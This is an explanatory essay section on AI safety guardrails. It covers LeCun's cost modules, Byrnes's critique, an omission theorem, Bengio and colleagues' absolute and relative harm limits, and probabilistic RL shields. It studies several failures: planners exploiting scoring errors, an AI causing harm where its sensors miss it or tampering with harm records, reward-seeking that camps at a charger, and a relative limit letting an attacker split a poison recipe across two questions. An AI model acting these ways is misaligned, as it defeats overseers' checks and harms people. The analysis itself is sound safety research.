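The frozen network has to generalize correctly to scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic, which predicts future costs, has to generalize correctly to plans unlike any the system has tried. Planning makes both tasks harder because it searches for whatever gets the lowest cost, including plans that get a low cost only through a scoring error. In another of Byrnes's examples, films of happy people also lower the cost, so the AI starts making its own and finds that certain odd textures get an absurdly low cost. Making the cost term immutable also preserves errors like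 this one. A penalty on unusual plans might help, though Byrnes expects the obvious versions to cripple the system's ability to learn and do research.

### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter noted that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network generalize, but thought it could make labelling harder, since people would have to rate a description they can't read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its internal variables may change while the cost module that reads them stays fixed. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning, perhaps so much that its higher levels barely change in five years. That would keep the variables' meanings stable for the cost module, but it would severely limit the system's ability to learn how the world works, which is its main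 attraction.

Another suggestion was to train a network on large amounts of video first, so that it learns how people behave, and then use it to rate their feelings. Byrnes answered that a network trained only to predict the next frame doesn't output ratings of how someone feels. Engineers would still need labelled examples, and his version already allows for such pretraining.

A more fundamental reply was that the heroin example shows only that LeCun picked a poor objective. A better one might be based on a prediction of how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's proposal is easy to improve, but said nobody has a version that gives strong reason to expect a safe system.

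*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an essay about LeCun's design under the name H-JEPA, proposes an "altruism controller" that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from terms such as power and resources, and trigger replanning if the plan is unusually selfish. The essay also suggests extra critics that check plans against human standards in ethics, science and other fields, but acknowledges that none of this is provably safe. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't know what code to write for such critics, even if only one person's opinions counted.

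Byrnes claims that LeCun's proposal, as written, would almost certainly produce AIs that want to kill people. This claim rests heavily on Byrnes's reading of a few phrases. Byrnes's weaker claim, that nobody yet knows how to write a cost that gives good reason for confidence, is much better supported. It is also enough to undermine a guarantee, because minimizing a cost guarantees good behavior only if the cost is low for the right things.

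LeCun returned to the idea of built-in drives in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI nurturing instincts. LeCun said submission to humans and empathy should be hard-wired guardrails, "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He would add many simpler rules, such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

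The simpler rules are promising because engineers can test whether a robot detects people and limits the speed of its arm. Submission is harder to define, because the definition must specify whom the robot should obey when two people disagree, or when its owner orders it to hurt a neighbor. Empathy requires the robot to recognize what people feel, which was also the difficulty with Byrnes's five questions. Even if each simple rule is good, the list will be incomplete.

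### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad it can be to leave something out of an objective. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little to gain a little more of something the objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

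Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 18.8.

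| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Objective fully maximized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system improves things at first, so an early test would look encouraging. It then gives up more and more diversity and well-being for shrinking gains.

In this example the damage stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when it can grow without limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of something is worth less and less relative to what must be given up to get it.

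The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its objective fully, and that it can always sacrifice an omitted attribute to increase a mentioned one. Real planners often stop early, and some omitted attributes improve along with the mentioned ones, as when a restaurant needs contented customers to make a profit. The result is best read as a warning about strong optimization, which is relevant here because LeCun wants his planners to become good at optimizing.

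One remedy is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody listed. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective. This provably helps if the robot doesn't waste resources, the objective always covers what people currently care about most, and the world changes slowly enough for them to keep up. The robot also mustn't interfere with the revisions. LeCun's immutable terms are hard to reconcile with this remedy, although engineers could still revise them between versions.

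Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much damage as failing to reward the right one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can reach a valuable goal by passing through a state that is useful only as a means. Suppose a robot earns 100 for a delivery and then has to spend 999 unrewarded steps on chores before it can make another, so it averages 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives it 5 for every step at the charger, it earns the most by never leaving the charger. This is a simple version of Byrnes's worry about hunger.

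The omission theorem applies to the agent whose actions the guardrail checks, but not directly to the guardrail, which limits the probability of harm rather than maximizing an objective. If neither the agent's task nor the definition of H mentions the carpet, the agent may ruin any amount of carpet to finish a second sooner, and the guardrail won't block it.

### Keeping several readings of "harm"

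In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that people state the harm in advance, possibly in ordinary language. The posterior covers both interpretations of that statement and theories of the world. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand, and suggest training a system to translate sentences into formal yes-or-no variables, with a probability for each possible translation. They describe how to do this as an open problem.

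For example, people tell the soup robot not to harm anyone, and it plans to clear its path by sounding a loud alarm. If "harm" means physical injury, the probability of harm is 0.001. If it also includes serious distress, the probability is 0.5, because the alarm may terrify a toddler. The posterior probability is 0.9 for the narrow reading and 0.1 for the wide one.

| How the guardrail treats the readings | Probability of harm | Verdict at C = 0.01 |
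|---|---|---|
| Uses only the most likely reading | 0.001 | Allow |
| Averages over both | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051 | Reject |
| Takes the highest | 0.5 | Reject |

A system that commits to the narrow reading ignores a one-in-ten chance that people meant something else. The other two methods raise the estimated risk when the meaning is in doubt, so the robot can stop and ask. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same effect in their 2026 paper.

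The average blocks the alarm only while the wide reading has a weight above about 0.018. Taking the highest probability doesn't depend on the exact weight, but the designer must first decide which readings are plausible enough to count, as with the cautious theories.

A designer could also write one cost term for each reading, but averaging the terms would again take probabilities, this time of the readings.

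The weights of the readings are harder to check than a forecast of scalds, because no log records how often the wide reading was correct unless people go back and rule on individual cases. The method also fails if the intended reading is missing or has almost no weight. Bengio and colleagues call the required property "semantic coverage", which means that the predictor must not confidently exclude what people meant unless the data logically rule it out. They assume that enough data and computation will provide this, citing the language skills of existing models and the many paraphrases, translations and measurements that a correct reading has to fit. They recommend testing the assumption, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates a question.

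### When the record of harm fails

Even when harm is clearly defined, the data may not distinguish that definition from a different one. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that make the same predictions about everything except H. The first sets H = 1 when harm has occurred, and the second sets H = 1 when the system has recorded a harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.

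When the recording fails, the evidence favors the wrong theory. Suppose the "occurred" and "recorded" theories start with equal weight, and the soup scalds someone while a cupboard door blocks the camera. The log shows no harm. The "recorded" theory, which accounts for the blocked camera, assigned that entry a probability of 0.99, while the "occurred" theory assigned it 0.01. The weight of the "occurred" theory drops from 0.5 to 0.01, and after a second such accident it is about 0.0001.

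Now the robot considers carrying the soup behind the door again, with a 0.5 chance of a scald that the camera would miss. Before the first accident, the probability of harm averaged over the two theories was 0.25. After two accidents it is about 0.00005, which is below even a limit of 0.001. If an engineer checks the guardrail against the log, it will look well calibrated, because the log contains only recorded harms.

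The cautious rule gives some protection. If α, the cut-off for plausible theories, is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the "occurred" theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. It can't stop a camera from breaking by itself. After a failure, the correct theory may drop out of the set.

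Cost terms are vulnerable too, because they act on what the system perceives or predicts. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that an AI could arrange for bad things to happen where it wouldn't observe them, without altering its "immutable" cost module.

The 2026 paper partly separates facts from records. Its training data distinguish "the operator reported no injury" from "nobody was injured", and the predictor must treat the truth of the report as a separate unknown. It can therefore assign a low probability to the report being true, provided it has learned the intended meaning of "injured". But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network may contain knowledge it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting a system's knowledge.

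### Who decides what counts

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people should make, and they don't try to resolve it. They write that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the predictor's training. This is a good reason to think the predictor won't learn to exploit gaps in the definition, but it is less reassuring about the agent whose actions the guardrail checks, which may gain from every gap it finds.

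The proposed examples of harm leave choices open. One is a concentration of resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold", and another is severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users of a chatbot. Someone has to choose the threshold and N, because no posterior can determine them.

Keeping several readings of "harm" helps more when people had one meaning in mind and expressed it vaguely than when they disagree. The 2026 paper treats contested moral claims as records of who said what, and offers no guarantee that the predictor will find the moral truth. If nine people in ten think that frightening a toddler isn't harm and the tenth thinks it is, a weight of 0.1 on the wide reading describes the split in opinion but doesn't determine whether the robot may sound the alarm.

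## Must the limit be absolute, or can it be relative to doing nothing?

A fixed limit on the probability of harm is of little use when the harm is likely whatever the guardrail decides. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider harms such as a concentration of resources in a single actor. Suppose the chance of that is 20% even if the AI system never answers a question. A guardrail with C = 0.01 would block every answer, including a cake recipe, and the chance would still be 20%. The guardrail in their paper instead limits how much an answer adds to the risk.

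### Comparing an answer with silence

The guardrail estimates the probability of harm twice: p₁ if the system releases its answer, and p₀ if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α

The designer chooses α, which limits how much an answer may multiply the odds of harm. With α = ln 2 (about 0.69), the guardrail withholds any answer that would at least double the odds. Negative differences count as zero, so an answer that makes harm less likely passes for any α above zero.

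Both estimates concern what releasing or withholding the answer would cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies either choice. Suppose a system mostly answers questions about drug doses when the user is a nurse. Overdoses will be rarer after conversations in which it answered, but that doesn't mean answering prevents them. The predictor therefore has to learn to estimate what would happen if someone set the output to a given value.

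The predictor's answers are probabilities, and releasing one can change the event it describes. If the predictor announces a probability q that a bank will fail, some customers will withdraw their money. Suppose the true probability then becomes 0.1 + 0.5q. Announcing 0.2 is consistent, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. In other cases there may be several consistent values or none. The software around the predictor then has to choose a value by explicit, audited criteria, such as which one makes the harm H less likely, and the guardrail checks that value.

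Bengio and colleagues point out that this rule requires no assumption about the background probability of harm. If the system's answers can't affect whether the harm occurs, p₁ equals p₀ and every answer passes, including the cake recipe.

### What each rule lets through

The table compares three rules: the relative rule with α = ln 2, an absolute limit of 0.01 on p₁, and a limit of 0.01 on the added probability, p₁ − p₀.

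| Risk without the answer | Risk with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Relative rule | Absolute limit | Limit on added probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.30 | Withhold | Release | Release |
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.41 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.01 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

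The relative rule releases an answer that raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, which means ten extra harms in every hundred such cases, but withholds one that raises it from one in a million to ten in a million, an increase about 11,000 times smaller. At α = ln 2, a single answer can add up to 17 percentage points, taking the risk from 0.414 to 0.586. To keep the added probability below 0.01 whatever the background risk, α would have to be about 0.04.

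The weather forecasters' calculation supports limiting the added probability. If withholding an answer costs b and the harm costs L, releasing it has an expected loss of p₁L and withholding it has an expected loss of b + p₀L. Releasing is better when

p₁ − p₀ < b/L

When withholding the answer makes the harm impossible, p₀ is zero and the relative limit becomes the familiar C = b/L. So the absolute limit is right if doing nothing is completely safe, and otherwise the designer should subtract the risk of doing nothing. Both limits need calibrated probabilities, and the subtraction can also take a lot of computation. To measure a rise from 0.200 to 0.201 with a typical error of half the rise, a guardrail using plain sampling would need about 1.3 million simulated futures with the answer and as many without it.

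The log-odds rule has its own difficulty with small risks. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below some small ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. (The table assumes that ε is too small to matter.) If ε is 0.0001, the guardrail releases an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to ten in a million, because both numbers become 0.0001. Whenever the risk without the answer is below ε, this clipping turns the relative rule into an absolute limit, and the guardrail withholds the answer only if the risk with it is at least about 0.0002.

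Clipping is probably an improvement on a strict relative rule. A robot that stands still in an empty kitchen may have a one-in-a-billion chance of scalding someone. Picking up a cup of lukewarm tea might raise that chance to one in a million, and a strict relative rule would forbid it because the chance is 1,000 times higher. Clipping also saves computation, since the guardrail no longer has to distinguish between tiny probabilities.

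The relative rule does better when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the robot is already holding a hot pot above a toddler, with a 0.05 chance of a scald if it stays put and a 0.01 chance if it sets the pot down. An absolute limit of 0.001 forbids setting the pot down, while the relative rule allows it. But the relative rule would also allow a third option with a risk of 0.06, because that raises the log-odds of a scald by only 0.19. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option. Where it isn't, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default action.

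A dangerous answer can also go undetected when the predictor is uncertain about the background. Suppose the predictor can't tell whether a country is calm or already in a crisis, and gives each possibility a weight of one half. In a crisis, the harm has a probability of 0.6 with or without the answer. In calm conditions, the answer raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, which is a rise of 7.0 in the log-odds. The average probability is 0.30 without the answer and 0.35 with it, which is a rise of only 0.23 in the log-odds, so the guardrail releases the answer. A more cautious version could compute the rise under each plausible theory and use the largest, as the 2024 paper does with the probability of harm.

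### When small rises add up

Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.6, which is below ln 2, and the risk after one answer becomes the background for the next. If the probability of harm starts at one in a million, 23 answers raise it to about one half, and the relative rule permits all of them. An absolute limit of 0.01 on the same eventual harm would block the sixteenth answer, which would raise the probability to 0.015.

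A relative limit can also let harm through when either of two answers would give an attacker the same missing information. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding only that answer, while treating all other questions the same way. Suppose an attacker lacks one step of a recipe for a poison and could get it by asking either of two questions. If the system would answer the second question anyway, withholding the answer to the first makes no difference, so the estimated rise in the probability of harm is zero. The same is true of the second question if the system would answer the first, so the guardrail can consistently release both answers. It could just as consistently withhold both, because releasing either one would then be dangerous by giving the attacker the missing step.

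Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the deployment as a whole. The log-odds of harm if the system uses the guardrail throughout may be at most A_safe higher than if it never answers anything. This comparison would expose both the 23 answers and the poison recipe.

But A_safe is still a relative limit. A_safe = 1 allows the whole deployment to multiply the odds of harm by up to 2.7, which could raise a risk from one in a million to 2.7 in a million, or from 0.20 to 0.40. Anyone who wants to limit the number of extra harms would have to make A_safe depend on the background risk.

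The rule for single answers also doesn't ensure that the whole deployment stays within A_safe. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check this or assume it for each harm and each deployment. If the rises in log-odds from each answer add up, a designer could divide A_safe among a limited number of answers. Under a total limit of 1, for example, 1,000 answers could each raise the log-odds by up to 0.001. If the background probability of harm is one in a million, enforcing that limit means detecting a relative change of 0.1%, which would take about a trillion simulated futures with plain sampling. A running budget is more practical, because most answers use up none of it. The 2026 paper leaves the details of such budgets to later work.

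### Does the relative rule rescue raw energies?

A relative rule looks like a better match for energies, since only differences between energies carry meaning. In terms of the harm weight Z_H and the safe weight Z_S, the rise in log-odds is

log(Z_H(release)/Z_S(release)) − log(Z_H(withhold)/Z_S(withhold))

Adding an offset to every outcome of releasing the answer doesn't change the first ratio, and adding one to every outcome of withholding it doesn't change the second. But a designer still needs the safe weights and can't compare only the energies of harm, for the same reason that those energies can't rank actions by risk.

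Comparing with doing nothing doesn't cancel the unit of energy. A rise of 0.5 at β = 1 becomes a rise of 1 at β = 2, so with α = ln 2 the guardrail switches from releasing to withholding. The problem is worse for energies trained with the hinge loss. As long as harm is less likely than not, the same gap between harm and safety minimizes that loss in every case, so the estimated rise is always zero and the guardrail releases everything.

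The number of harmful outcomes cancels only if it is the same with and without the answer. An answer that creates many new ways for harm to happen can make harm more likely without changing the lowest energy among harmful outcomes. The guardrail therefore still has to sum over the harmful outcomes, once with the answer and once without it.

A constant error in the log-odds does not affect the relative rule. LLaDA-Guard's assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common causes an error of this kind. If the error is the same with and without the answer, it cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the other. An absolute limit involves no subtraction, so the error from a wrong base rate remains.

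### Comparing with the safest action

In reinforcement learning, a "shield" is a guardrail that uses a model of the environment to block an agent's riskier actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

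where δ is between 0 and 1. The risk of an action is the lowest probability of later reaching an unsafe state that the agent can achieve after taking it. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. An agent whose three actions have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 may then choose either of the first two, whereas an absolute limit of 0.001 would leave it with none.

Jansen and colleagues chose this rule because when every action is risky, an absolute limit can leave an agent with no permitted move. They tested it in Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, though the shield improved its average score. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

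If the safest action has no risk, this formula blocks every action with even a slight risk, for any δ above zero. Without clipping, the log-odds rule would do much the same.

Relative shields also let small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shield permits two successive actions, although an agent that takes both exceeds a total risk limit of 0.1. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.) The paper also proves that no shield can enforce a total limit on every agent without restricting some agents that already meet it.

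For example, a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with one harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the limit on the total probability of harm is 0.5. A robot that would take the harmful action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that would take it only in the right room, but a robot that would take it in both rooms always causes harm. The shield can check only the room the robot has entered, so to stop the robot that is harmful in both rooms, it must sometimes interfere with one of the robots that meet the limit. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time has the same problem with A_safe.

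Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep track of what the agent has done so far. One version assumes that the agent will otherwise act as safely as possible, adds up the risk it takes beyond that, and allows only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. Another version learns from logs of past decisions which actions it can permit, and guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit if the model of the environment is right. It was considerably more permissive than their other safe shields, but it can need a very large number of recorded histories.

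*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines absolute and relative limits. Its shield first allows every action whose risk over a set number of steps is below a fixed limit. If there are none, it allows actions whose risk is within a set margin of the safest action's. With a limit of 0.001 and a margin of 0.05, the agent whose actions have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would have to take the one at 0.2. This seems sensible for a car at speed, which can't just stop. But the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken, so an agent could take risks that lead to a state where no action meets the fixed limit, and then be held only to the looser relative one.

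Brorholt and colleagues learn the model's probabilities as the agent explores, and they put an interval around each one. If the interval for an action's risk is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious version of their shield blocks the action and the optimistic version allows it. The cautious version is safer, but it can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would narrow the interval.

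### The safety theorem

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is about the predictor inside the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe, and they want to bound the chance that training produces one. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and K is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

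P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ K × R

Before training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most K, so during training it is at most K × R in every band. The average over the bands is therefore also at most K × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

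Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute K or R directly for a realistic system. They expect K to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers it toward the dangerous ones. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

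That number is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors of this kind could easily have a common cause. If 1% of predictors had learned that flattery is always harmless, that 1% might make all 10,000 errors. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter barely affect the training loss. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

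The appendix also argues that new networks can start out on the cautious side, because they give probabilities near one half and a dangerous mistake requires a low probability of harm. This argument suits an absolute limit better than the relative one. If a network puts the probability of harm at 0.5 with or without the answer, the estimated rise is zero and the relative rule releases everything, whereas a limit of 0.01 blocks everything. (Such a network would presumably answer every other question with 0.5 as well, which is of little use to anyone planning harm.)

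Another appendix gives a simpler result. If the predictor gets ever closer to the Bayesian posterior, its guarded deployment eventually becomes as safe as the posterior's. This requires no assumption about K, but it does require the posterior's own deployment to stay within A_safe.

Both results measure safety by the posterior probability of harm, not the true probability. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an answer can make harm far more likely in reality without changing the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also leave out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, questions designed to fool the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact.

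### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero announced the paper in July 2026 and described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't provide an absolute guarantee. LawZero doesn't appear to have published test results for a working guardrail by early December 2026. In late November, its *Research* page listed overview papers and one set of experiments, which tested whether existing language models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it doesn't test either of the guardrail's limits.

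LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that in September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It describes a guardrail that blocks an action when the risk crosses a threshold, but doesn't specify whether that threshold is absolute or relative to doing nothing.
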